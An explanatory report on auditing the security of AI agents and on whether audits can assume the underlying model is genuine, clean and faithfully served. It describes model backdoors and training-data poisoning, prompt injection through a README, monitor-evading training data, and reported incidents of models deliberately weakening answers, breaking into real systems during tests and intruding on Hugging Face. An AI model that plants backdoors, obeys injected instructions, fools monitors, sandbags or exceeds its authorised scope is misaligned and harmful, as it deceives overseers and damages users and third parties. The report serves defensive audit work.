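# Trusting the Foundation Model in Security Audits of AI Agents

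## What does it mean to trust the model in an agent audit?

A large language model takes in text and produces text. In an AI agent, the model's output determines the next step, and ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries it out through tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. The harness also supplies the prompts, memory, tools and permissions. Most agents use a foundation model, a general-purpose language model that one company trains and many others build on. Its weights, the numbers learned in training, determine how it behaves.

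An agent audit is a structured examination of an agent's security, either before deployment or after an incident. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of AI developers), treats the harness as a natural place for logging and control because every action passes through it. An auditor finds much of the evidence there. Many audits don't examine the foundation model itself. They assume that nobody has tampered with it and that the provider is running the model it claims to run.

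### One tool call, from request to log

A coding agent is a good example because its tools are powerful. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how one such agent works internally. The agent, Codex CLI, is an OpenAI product that runs on a developer's own computer and can use the shell, the program that executes typed commands. Suppose a developer asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project, and the developer's account holds a credential, a secret key that permits changes to the company's shared code.

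The harness first assembles text for the model. In Codex, this text includes general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the sandbox (the limits on which files and network addresses a command can reach), any standing instructions for the project, the current folder and finally the developer's request. An auditor wants to know where each piece came from and who could have written it, since any of it may influence what the model does.

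The harness then sends everything to the LLM service, which consists of the model and the servers and software that run it. OpenAI's server arranges the final prompt and controls the system message, which has the highest priority. The service returns the model's reasoning as a readable summary plus an encrypted version that the server can decrypt. An auditor on the customer's side can record little more than what the harness sent and what the service returned.

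In Bolin's example, the model outputs a structured request to run a command that displays the README. The command has not yet run on the developer's machine. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same arrangement for its own models: "The model never runs anything on its own." At this point, an auditor compares the proposed command with the developer's request, looks for what in the context led to it, and finds out whether anyone checked it. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises developers to review each proposed call against an approved scope, pause high-risk changes for human approval, and enforce file and network limits independently.

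Then the harness runs the command, and the auditor can check more conventional evidence: which account ran it, which credentials were within reach, which files changed, and whether the sandbox applied. It is easy to get the sandbox wrong because it may not cover every tool. Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool, and tools that the user connects from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Anthropic runs web searches and certain code on its own servers and returns a record of what ran, so the customer's auditor has that record but can't observe the execution directly.

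Finally, the harness adds the command's output to the conversation and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a closing message. A log of commands alone would be a poor basis for an audit because it doesn't show what led to each command. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file deletion, which looks the same in an ordinary system log whether the user asked for it or a poisoned document induced it. The paper's proposed audit record, Agent-BOM, therefore also stores the source of each input and how far to trust it, the stated basis for each decision, and, for each command, where its parameters came from, whether the user confirmed it, and what it changed.

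### "Trusted" and "trustworthy"

No audit can check every part of a computer down to the chips, so an auditor works from a threat model, which states what the attacker can and cannot do. For the coding agent, the auditor might assume that the attacker can write web pages the agent reads but cannot control the laptop's operating system. The trusted computing base is the set of parts that the analysis assumes are sound and whose failure would break security. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, gives an older and narrower definition, which covers all the hardware and software protection mechanisms in a system that enforce a security policy.

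In computer security, calling a component trusted means that security depends on it, whereas in everyday speech it is a compliment. Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, in the chapter *What Is Security Engineering?*, adopts the US National Security Agency (NSA) definition: a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In Anderson's example, an NSA employee seen selling secret keys to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy. Gollmann (2006), in *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, writes that trusted components "are those that can hurt you", and recalls that in the 1980s a component had to come with evidence before anyone called it trustworthy.

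Gollmann complains that people have since come to confuse the two words, even in the glossary of an industry group that designs security hardware. Readers of an agent audit can make the same mistake. If the report lists the model as trusted, they may assume that everything on that list passed a check, when nobody checked any of it.

Under Anderson's definition, whether the model is trusted depends on how the system works, not on how an author classifies the model. If the coding agent can reach the developer's key and runs any command the model proposes, a bad model breaks security. Security depends less on the model if separate software blocks every command outside a narrow set. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) takes this second approach and leaves language models outside the trusted computing base, on the ground that their outputs must pass through fixed enforcement rules before taking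 effect. The threat model in *Agent libOS* (2026) even allows the attacker to control the model's output.

A third position is to trust the model's weights but not its output. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes the weights in the trusted computing base but calls the model an untrusted code generator, whose output needs validation before it runs. An operator can depend on having the right weights and still expect some bad output from them. Similarly, *AGATE* (2026), a design for defending agents while they run, disregards a model's own assurance that an action is safe or approved.

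### Three claims inside one assumption

Li and colleagues place the model on the trusted side. They assume that the attacker cannot compromise the underlying LLM service, for example by modifying the weights or deploying a backdoored foundation model. It helps to split the assumption into three claims, because each can fail while the others hold, and each needs different evidence:

- Genuine weights: the weights in use are those that the developer released.
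- Clean weights: those weights contain no planted behaviour.
- Faithful service: the service runs that model, unaltered, on every request.

The claim that the weights are genuine is false if someone alters them after release (weight tampering) or if a customer downloads a doctored copy under a familiar name.

Clean weights are a separate matter. A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only under a chosen condition, and that condition is its trigger. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes the idea as a rule with two branches, which in simplified notation reads:

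$$\pi_\theta(s)=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{harmful}}(s) & \text{if } T(s)=1\\ \pi_{\text{normal}}(s) & \text{if } T(s)=0\end{cases}$$

Here *s* is the agent's whole situation: the current conversation, surroundings such as retrieved documents and tool descriptions, stored memory and the state of the harness. The agent's policy *π* gives the probability of each possible output or action in that situation, and *θ* stands for the model's weights. *T* equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The trigger can be a rare phrase, a date, a combination of ordinary terms, the name of a tool, or something that builds up over several exchanges. A backdoored model in the coding agent might write sound code for months and send out the developer's key only in one company's projects. Matsuoka concludes that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify its behaviour inside a particular harness,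 because the trigger may depend on things that exist only in that harness.

The formula also shows why backdoors are easy to confuse with other attacks. An attacker can produce the same conduct by planting the malicious rule in the weights, in the agent's memory or in a harness plug-in. Matsuoka reserves the term "model-weight backdoor" for a rule in the weights, and this report uses "backdoor" in that sense from here on. Even an exact copy of the official release can contain a backdoor, because the developer may have planted it or trained the model on data that someone else had poisoned.

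Faithful service can fail without an attacker, because the provider may itself route a request to a different model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex that look for suspicious cybersecurity activity and route high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic, and the request logs show which model responded. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an option that customers can switch on, which has a second model answer requests that the first model's safety classifiers decline. For roughly an hour afterwards, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the second model. Each response names the model that produced it, but an auditor who read only the agent's configuration file would attribute those decisions to the wrong model. Evaluation software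 has begun to account for such switches. According to *Fallbacks*, from the UK AI Security Institute, the institute's testing tool Inspect records which model served each generation.

However, a correct model name in a log does not prove that the model ran unaltered. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would give deliberately weakened help with some requests about building frontier language models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to the company's description, quoted by Willison (2026), the methods were changes to the prompt, steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal signals as it runs) and small trained modifications to the weights, not a switch to another model. The logged name would therefore presumably have stayed correct even when the model was altered. After criticism, Anthropic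 decided to make the restriction visible.

Li and colleagues' assumption is about what an adversary can do, so it does not cover how the provider itself routes requests. An audit that attributes a decision to a named model also needs to be able to claim that the provider routed the request to that model.

### What a sound model can still do

Suppose that all three claims hold. The coding agent can still leak the developer's key.

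Prompt injection can make a model do harm even when its weights are genuine and clean and the service is faithful. The model follows instructions hidden in content that the agent reads. In an example from *SoK*, an attacker adds a line to a project's README telling the AI to download and run a program. A careless harness passes the line along with the rest of the file, and the model calls the shell tool. Newer models resist these attacks much better than older ones. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, reported by The Decoder, show that attackers had no success in 129 browser scenarios and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Attackers who can try many agents many times would still expect to succeed occasionally.

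An agent can go wrong without an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum includes among its risks an agent that carries out a harmless request in a way the user never intended. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a processor's memory protection works the same way every time, whereas a language model can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, and nobody can prove that it will always enforce a policy. The paper proposes checking the model's decisions against reliable information from outside the model.

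Recklessness is the most uncomfortable case. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards included in released versions. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming the exercise covered it. Anthropic reported no tampering with the models. It attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and a readiness to do harm in pursuit of a task. It looked for a single root cause in the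 training but did not find one. Its pre-release audits had not warned of anything this severe.

The commands in the coding agent's log after a leak may therefore have several possible explanations. Matsuoka notes that backdoors, implants in memory or the harness, and prompt injection can all leave the same trace of tool use, yet each requires different forensic evidence and different repairs. Assuming that the model is uncompromised rules out a backdoor before the investigation starts.

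### Hosted and downloaded models

Where the model runs affects how much of the assumption an auditor could check. Codex normally calls OpenAI's servers, but Bolin explains that a user can point it at any service with the same interface. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes it as model-agnostic for that reason. A company could connect Codex to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, on its own server. This would give the auditor more access to the model without changing the shell, the sandbox or the developer's key.

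| Claim | Hosted service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine weights | The auditor relies on the provider's statement | The auditor can compare the file with the developer's published copy |
| Clean weights | The auditor can send prompts and study the answers | The auditor can also examine the weights and the model's internal signals |
| Faithful service | The auditor sees the model names that the provider reports | The customer runs the serving software and can inspect it |

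In a middle case, a hosting company serves an open-weight model. The customer can download a reference copy but still cannot directly see what the host is running.

Running a model locally also changes what a compromise could achieve. Matsuoka observes that a model on an isolated machine cannot send data out on its own, even if its weights encode malicious behaviour, whereas a hosted provider can retain a customer's prompts without any backdoor. Running the model locally does little to protect the coding agent if its shell can reach the internet, because the model can then send data out through the harness.

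Having the model file helps an auditor least in checking that the weights are clean. A match with the developer's published copy proves that the two files are identical, so any backdoor in the developer's copy is also in the customer's. The weights are a very large set of numbers with no readable instructions, so an auditor cannot search them for a malicious rule as a programmer might search source code.

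## How do published agent audits exclude the model, and why?

Agent-BOM, the audit record that Li and colleagues propose, is a good example of the exclusion because it is a complete audit method and has a place for the model. It is named after the software bill of materials, which lists the components in a piece of software. Such a list shows which tools an agent has, but not why it used one in a given case. Li and colleagues therefore add a record of what led to each action. An auditor should be able to use the result to answer six questions: where a risk entered, how it developed during the task, whether it persisted, whether it spread to other agents, what triggered the dangerous action, and what damage followed.

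### The graph and the audit rule

The record is a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). For an agent system *S*, Li and colleagues write it as

$$B_S=(A,V,E,\alpha)$$

where *A* is the set of agents, *V* the nodes, *E* the edges, and *α* a function that attaches security information to nodes and edges.

The nodes form two layers. The static layer contains what the agent has before a task begins: its code, prompts, tools, skills (packaged procedures it can load), long-term memory and foundation model. The runtime layer contains what arises during the task: outside inputs, the goal as the agent understood it, the agent's context, reasoning, decisions and actions, and the observed results of those actions.

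Some edges link an agent to its parts, including the model it uses. Others order the runtime states so an auditor can trace a goal to a decision and then to an action. Edges between the layers show which tool an action invoked or which memory the agent read, and edges between agents show messages and delegated tasks. The security information includes source, integrity and user confirmation.

An audit rule has four parts:

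$$\mathcal{R}=\langle v_{\text{entry}},\ \mathcal{P}_{\text{back}},\ \mathcal{P}_{\text{fwd}},\ \mathcal{C}\rangle$$

The auditor begins at the entry, *v*<sub>entry</sub>, the node or edge where something looks wrong. The auditor follows the edges upstream to find the origin (the backward trace, *P*<sub>back</sub>) and downstream to find out whether the problem affected later decisions, the outside world or other agents (the forward trace, *P*<sub>fwd</sub>). The auditor calls the path a violation only if all the conditions in the set *C* hold.

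For example, in one attack from the researchers' own test, an attacker gets an agent to save a deletion command in its long-term memory, disguised as a maintenance rule. In a later session, the agent retrieves the rule and deletes its own workspace. The auditor starts at the tool call that ran the command and traces backward to the retrieved memory. A second audit path connects that memory to the outside input that planted it. Tracing forward from the tool call, the auditor finds an observation that the workspace is gone. It records tool misuse because the command was dangerous, untrusted content had produced it, and the damage went beyond the task.

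Li and colleagues wrote ten rules of this form, one for each risk in the Agentic Top 10 list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance.

| OWASP risk | Where the auditor starts | What confirms the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | The agent's goal | Untrusted content changed the goal, and the new goal drove later actions |
| Tool misuse | A tool | Untrusted content shaped a dangerous call whose effects went beyond the task |
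| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent's reasoning | A false or unverified claim of authority led to a high-privilege action |
| Supply-chain vulnerabilities | Static parts, "e.g." tools, skills and prompts | The agent loaded an untrusted part, which then influenced what it did |
| Unexpected code execution | A tool | Code from an untrusted source ran and affected the system |
| Memory and context poisoning | A memory write or the context | Untrusted content influenced later reasoning or actions |
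| Insecure communication between agents | A message | Nothing legitimate in the sender's activity explains the message, and the receiver acted on it |
| Cascading failures | A message | The same error spread beyond one agent |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | Outside input or an observation | The agent relied on false or unverified content and bypassed user confirmation |
| Rogue agents | The agent's identity, system prompt or strategy | The agent's own configuration is malicious, and its behaviour spread to other agents |

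### The test on OpenClaw

The researchers tried the method on OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run tools, send email and exchange messages with other agents. They used GPT-5 as the model. A plug-in gathered the static parts from OpenClaw's code and configuration, and the runtime states from its logs. The researchers also added recording at points that ordinary logs miss, such as when the harness assembles the full prompt.

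Four staged attacks together covered the ten risks. One was the poisoned memory. In another, a weather skill secretly read sensitive files, sent their contents out and deleted local resources. The third targeted a system with one planning agent and two agents that carried out its plans. The attacker altered the goal in a message, and the confusion spread from agent to agent. In the last, a rogue agent told a second agent that it could send email without asking the user. The second agent stored this as a preference and later acted on it.

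Agent-BOM reconstructed the path in all four cases, which shows that the method can work but not how accurate it is. The researchers staged the attacks themselves, so they knew where each one began, and they give no rate of missed attacks or false alarms. They acknowledge that gaps in the logs can leave the graph incomplete.

The team also chose only attacks that entered through memory, a skill, a message or a system prompt. They assumed throughout that GPT-5 was sound, and they could not have examined its weights anyway because OpenAI does not publish them.

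### A node for the model, but no way to suspect it

In their threat model, Li and colleagues rule out an attacker "modifying model weights or deploying backdoored foundational models". They also assume that the operating system kernel, cryptography, sandboxes and the software that collects the audit data can be trusted.

The rest of the design doesn't fit this neatly. The graph has a node for the model and an edge linking each agent to it. The supply-chain rule covers compromised outside components, "such as vulnerable models, malicious skills, or tampered prompt templates". OWASP's category seems at least as broad, since a summary on the website Brownpipe includes models and model weights in it. Yet Li and colleagues list tools, skills and prompts as the places where an auditor should start, not the model. None of the other nine rules starts at the model either.

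The paper could be defended in two ways. Its list of starting points begins with "e.g.", so an auditor could add the model, and "vulnerable" may mean easy to manipulate, which is a different problem from a backdoor. But an auditor who started at the model would have to show that its capabilities were malicious or untrusted, and the paper gives no method for that. The auditor could read the weather skill's code and see that it did much more than report the weather, but can't read a model's weights that way.

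The auditor could at least use the graph's source and integrity fields to record where the model came from and whether the file matches the published one, but none of the four test cases includes this record. Under the published rules, an auditor can note which model an agent uses but has no procedure for suspecting it, so a backward trace that should end at a backdoored model would have to end somewhere else.

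### How other papers word the exclusion

Like Agent-BOM, *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excludes the model. It studies threats to the same agent and makes the broadest trust assumption of the papers compared here, covering the agent's core, the host computer, the infrastructure that runs the model and the weights. It explicitly places weight poisoning out of scope, and the only supply-chain attackers it considers work through plug-ins, software packages and outside tools.

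Other researchers trust the model less. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness that checks each action the model proposes against a set of permissions. The paper treats the model as an unreliable component that outsiders can manipulate, but not as a "malicious principal", an actor with harmful aims of its own. *What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces tool calls back to the passages that caused them. It calls the agent "honest but vulnerable" and credits the assumption to *MindGuard* (2025), an earlier system for tracing tool calls.

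Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, go further with a design in which the harness writes every audit record, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. They still put a compromised inference server, the machine that runs the model, out of scope, and their trust model does not mention the weights.

*Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) trains software to recognise compromised agents from their activity. Sanna describes an attacker who can modify weights, but excludes weight tampering from the study because detecting it requires model inspection or activation analysis (the study of a model's internal signals). Agent-BOM has a similar tension.

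Two further papers focus on attacks that arrive through an agent's inputs and components. *AgentSecBench* (2026) measures defences against prompt injection under what Alpay and Alpay call an application-layer threat model. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), which studies self-improving defences, rules out any change to the model's parameters or the harness.

These papers make different assumptions. In the following table, "assumed" includes both attacks that the researchers place out of scope and attacks they declare impossible, since nobody looks for either kind.

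| Work | How it treats the model | Genuine weights | Clean weights | Faithful service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | No modified weights or backdoored models | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed against attackers |
| Deng and colleagues | Weights and inference infrastructure trusted | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Jin and colleagues | Unreliable but not malicious; training-time attacks not addressed | Not mentioned | Assumed | Not mentioned |
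| Gao and colleagues | "Honest but vulnerable"; attackers cannot modify it | Assumed | Assumed | Not mentioned |
| Shah and Kathrotia | Compromised inference server out of scope | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Assumed against attackers |
| Sanna | Weight tampering needs other methods | Assumed | Poisoned training data in scope, but only simulated | Not mentioned |
| Alpay and Alpay | No weight compromise, poisoned training data or access to the running process | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed against attackers |
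| *Beyond Handcrafted Security* | Attackers cannot modify the parameters | Assumed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Sanna's entry for clean weights needs some explanation because one of the study's two attacks is poisoned training data, which would normally produce a backdoor in the weights. Sanna simulated this attack by putting three to five malicious examples into the agent's instructions. The other attack replaced the agent's tools with compromised versions. No model's weights changed in any of the 1,198 recorded runs, so the results provide little evidence about backdoors in the sense used here.

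The same study shows why an unmentioned claim can matter. A detector trained on one model's activity was right 92.7% of the time on that model but 49.2% of the time on others, no better than chance. When Sanna trained a detector on all six models and included the model's name as an input, accuracy was 90.6%. Such a detector depends on having the correct model name, so its accuracy would presumably fall if a provider switched models without saying so. Sanna reached all six models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and so relied on others to serve the model named in each request.

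Some papers leave the model out without saying so. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives its auditor the agent's source code, configuration, prompts, tool definitions, permission settings and built-in defences, but the list does not include the model's weights or origin. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) similarly gives its auditor the code repository and a controlled copy of the running system. This is worse for the reader than an explicit exclusion like the one in Li and colleagues' threat model, because the reader has to work out from what is missing that nobody checked the model.

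### The case for leaving the model out

An audit has to trust some components, because an auditor who doubted the kernel, the cryptography, the logs and the model would never finish. *SoK* puts the model's weights in the same trusted group as the system prompt and the store of secret keys. Audits that trust the model still find serious problems. Lv and colleagues found 44 vulnerabilities in five popular open-source coding agents and triggered all of them in a running agent. Twelve already have numbers in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws. Liang and colleagues assembled 72 publicly reported vulnerabilities from 12 agent projects, and their system found and exploited 59.3% of them on average without being given their locations. The attacks in both studies start from outside input, and developers need to fix these flaws even if the model is sound.

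That is a good argument for having a trusted base, but a weaker one for including the model in it. It is odd to trust the model on the same terms as the kernel, because the model chooses the commands that the kernel carries out. In Agent-BOM, the model's reasoning and decisions also lie on the paths that the auditor is tracing.

Agentao shows that the trusted base can be smaller. Jin and colleagues trust the host application, the enforcement code and the operating system, but not the plans the model produces. The harness allows each proposed tool call, asks for confirmation or refuses it, and by default it refuses malformed calls and calls to unknown tools. This approach controls actions better than it explains them. Li and colleagues want to know why an agent acted, and much of that explanation comes from the model. Shah and Kathrotia's records help because the harness writes them, but a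 record of everything the model read still doesn't show why it chose one action over another.

### Access to the model

Lack of access is probably the most practical reason for excluding the model. If audits required access to the weights and the server, few companies that use hosted models could have their agents audited.

This reason does not apply to open-weight models, where the exclusion is hardest to defend. The company chose a specific checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, from a specific publisher, and it has the file and can examine it. Suppose the company connects its coding agent to a model it downloaded from a little-known publisher and also installs a weather skill from a stranger. Under Li and colleagues' rules, an auditor would check where the skill came from and what it does, but would trust the model without checking it, even though the model has far more influence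 over the agent.

Several of the researchers who exclude the model were in this position or close to it. Alpay and Alpay tested two small open-weight models from the Qwen3 family. Three of Sanna's six models were also open-weight, although Sanna used them through a remote service. Gao and colleagues' method requires access to the model's internals because it reads the attention matrices, which show how strongly each part of the output draws on each part of the input. One of the main uses they propose is in agents that run on a company's own copy of a model such as Llama. They can reasonably assume an honest model because they study injection, but lack of access can't be their reason for excluding it.

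Examining a downloaded model would not settle whether it is clean. Matsuoka describes current weight scanners as promising but incomplete, even against a limited range of attacks. Some useful checks are much simpler. Matsuoka recommends a cryptographic identity, a kind of fingerprint, for the base model, adapters (small sets of extra weights), the tokenizer (which splits text into units for the model), prompt templates and the software that runs the model. An auditor with the files can record these fingerprints and compare them with the publishers' versions. This tests whether the weights are genuine, which six of the eight papers in the comparison assume.

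Even with a hosted model, the auditor can ask the provider for evidence. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), issued in January by a centre within the agency, asks what documentation from model developers would help companies that build agents to assess security risks, and whether it differs between open and closed models. Evidently there was no settled answer, but an auditor could still report what the provider supplied and what it declined to supply.

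### A separate skill

Sanna sets weight tampering aside because of the expertise needed to detect it. Agent auditors read code, logs and permissions. Lv and colleagues expect the auditor to be a maintainer or an in-house security engineer, and few people in those jobs know how to look for a backdoor in billions of weights. An unskilled inspection could be worse than none if it produced false confidence.

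But if a job needs a different specialist, the usual response is to hire one or say that nobody has done the job, not to assume that the result would have been good. Financial and security auditors often leave a supplier's controls to someone else, and they formally disclose this in the report as a carve-out. Some checks also need no special knowledge of neural networks, such as comparing a model file with the publisher's copy or recording where it came from.

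The harder problem is that if scanners miss some backdoors, a company could pay a specialist to inspect the model and still not know whether the weights are clean. This is a fair reason to limit how much of an agent audit covers the model, but not to write "we assume the model is sound" without comment, because the reader needs to know that the uncertainty remains.

### The more common attack

Prompt injection is a more familiar danger than a backdoored model and takes much less effort. The attacker only has to put text where an agent will read it, while a backdoor requires access to the model's training or distribution. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a summary of the responses to NIST's request, describes indirect prompt injection, which is hidden in outside content, as the consensus top threat. The security company ReversingLabs reports a similar order in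 OWASP's 2026 list for language model applications, which is separate from the agentic list, with prompt injection still in the top two, supply-chain risks fourth, and data and model poisoning fifth. An auditor with two weeks should spend most of that time on injection.

However, these rankings may not reflect how often backdoors occur, because an untriggered backdoor leaves no incident to count. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) lists prompt injection among the industry's biggest challenges, but also warns that poisoned training data can plant backdoors whose triggers may turn up in an agent's ordinary inputs. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026), a survey that covers model tampering, adds that tests may miss triggers tied to particular real workflows. The evidence is also partly circular, because investigators who assume the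 model is sound will tend to blame injection or poisoned memory for an unexplained action, which makes backdoors look rarer in their reports.

An attack's potential damage matters as well as its frequency. An injected web page affects the agents that read it, while a backdoor in a popular model could affect every agent built on that model. Matsuoka therefore lists a model's market share among the factors to consider when assessing the threat.

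NIST's request lists models with planted backdoors as a separate category from attacks through data and misbehaviour by uncompromised models. An auditor can agree that injection is the top priority and still include backdoored models in the audit. Recording a downloaded model's source and comparing its fingerprint with the publisher's takes very little time away from testing for injection.

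## How can a model be compromised before it reaches the agent?

Someone could interfere with a model at any step from training to loading. Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model for its coding agent. The developer has trained, stored and published the model, a public hub has distributed it, and a third party may have converted it to a smaller format. Software on the company's server then loads it along with several supporting files. If a provider runs the model instead, it usually skips the public hub, but most of the other steps still happen inside the provider's systems, where the customer can't see them.

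The table is in the order of this chain. "Laboratory" means researchers have produced this kind of compromise on purpose, "observed" means something similar happened to a real service, and "possible" means Matsuoka lists the route as one way a backdoor could enter.

| Step | Who could interfere | Access needed | Claim that fails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone who writes on the web; data contractors | A place in the data | Clean weights | Laboratory |
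| Training run | The developer's staff or an intruder | Control of the training | Clean weights | Laboratory |
| Stored weights | The same people | Permission to change the stored file | Clean weights | Possible |
| Release | Whoever controls the publishing account | Publishing credentials | Genuine weights | Possible |
| Model hub | Hub staff, an intruder, or someone who uploads a lookalike | Control of the hub's storage, or only a user account | Genuine weights | Intrusion observed, no altered public model found |
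| Fine-tune or adapter | Its author, or whoever supplied its data | A copy of the model, or a place in the data | Clean weights | Laboratory |
| Merge or quantisation | Whoever makes the new version | A copy of the model | Genuine weights, and clean weights if the change is malicious | Possible |
| Chat template and loader | Whoever packages the model | Permission to edit the supporting files | Faithful service | Laboratory |
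| Inference server | The provider's staff, an intruder, or a software supplier | Control of the server or of software on it | Faithful service | Altered prompt observed |

An auditor who compares a model's fingerprint with that of the official copy can detect only changes made after release.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker needs the least access at the first step, because developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, and anyone can add to the web. Earlier research usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption an attacker would have to plant an unrealistic number of documents to compromise a large model.

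Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights). Every size was trained on the standard amount of text for that size, about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

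The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable a piece of text is, and they considered an increase of 50 a sign of noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in every size of model by the end of training. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

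This result is worrying, but the figure of 250 documents applies only to a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. The coding agent's owner is more worried about a backdoor that makes the model send out a secret key, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more documents. They did find the same pattern with a second behaviour, switching from English to German, in a smaller experiment that resumed the training of an existing model. In that experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

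They also put their poisoned documents straight into the training set, while a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. And they didn't test whether a backdoor planted this early survives post-training, the later stages in which a developer turns a raw model into a well-behaved assistant. The earlier evidence they cite is inconclusive. One study found that gibberish backdoors survived, but in models of at most 7 billion parameters and with less realistic amounts of training text. Another, by Anthropic, found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but its researchers had not planted them during the initial training.

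Getting text into the data a developer collects looks feasible, at least. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset. That share is over a thousand times the share needed to compromise the 13-billion-parameter model.

Two later results make it harder to rely on inspecting the data. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, asked a Claude model for training data that would get past a safety monitor and still misalign a small research model. The monitor resembled the ones Anthropic uses in production. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, but the test deliberately favoured it by letting it practise against the monitor, and real developers also have other defences.

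*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor once someone adds clean data of a similar kind. In one experiment with small models, the share of triggered responses showing the planted behaviour rose from 0% to 72%. A developer who tested the poisoned data alone would have concluded it was harmless.

An auditor will rarely see a model's training data, but a provider might offer "we screened our training data" as evidence that the weights are clean. These results give the auditor reason to ask what the screening involved and whether anyone tested the model trained on the full mixture.

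### The developer's own systems

Once training begins, only the developer or someone with access to its systems can interfere. Matsuoka notes that the original developer has unusually broad power to plant a backdoor, because it controls the training, the checkpoints, the evaluation and the records of where everything came from. A single employee would have less power, but might need only to add some examples to a dataset that colleagues already trust. Laboratory work leaves little doubt that planting a backdoor is technically possible. In a post introducing its research on finding backdoors, Microsoft recalls that Anthropic deliberately trained models with hidden behaviours, which a range of safety training methods then failed to remove.

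After training, the weights are stored as files, and anyone with permission to change these files could replace them with a version trained a little further. If this happens before release, the developer unknowingly publishes the altered version, so even weights that come from the real developer can be compromised.

Someone who steals the developer's publishing credentials can upload a different model under the developer's name without breaking into the storage. An auditor who then compares the customer's file with the official copy would find a match, because both are the attacker's. To detect the substitution, the auditor would need something the attacker couldn't also replace, such as a fingerprint the developer published elsewhere or a digital signature made with a key kept apart from the publishing account.

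### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the best-known public hub for open-weight models, so a break-in there is about the closest thing on public record to a test of this part of the chain. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, an intruder entered part of its production infrastructure through a malicious dataset. The dataset ran code on one of the company's machines by exploiting two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded data. The intruder then gained control of the machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. An autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole attack. The company did not yet know which model was behind it, but Fortune (2026) later reported that OpenAI had disclosed the involvement of its own models.

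Hugging Face said it found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site). It also said it had verified that its published packages and container images, the bundles of software that its servers run, were clean. Finding no evidence of tampering with the models is a slightly weaker claim than verifying that the packages are clean, which is understandable given how many models strangers upload.

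*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary on a personal website, sensibly warns that an intruder may have had the access needed to ship an unauthorised package even if none shipped. It also warns that a log search covers only the logs that exist and that somebody reviewed.

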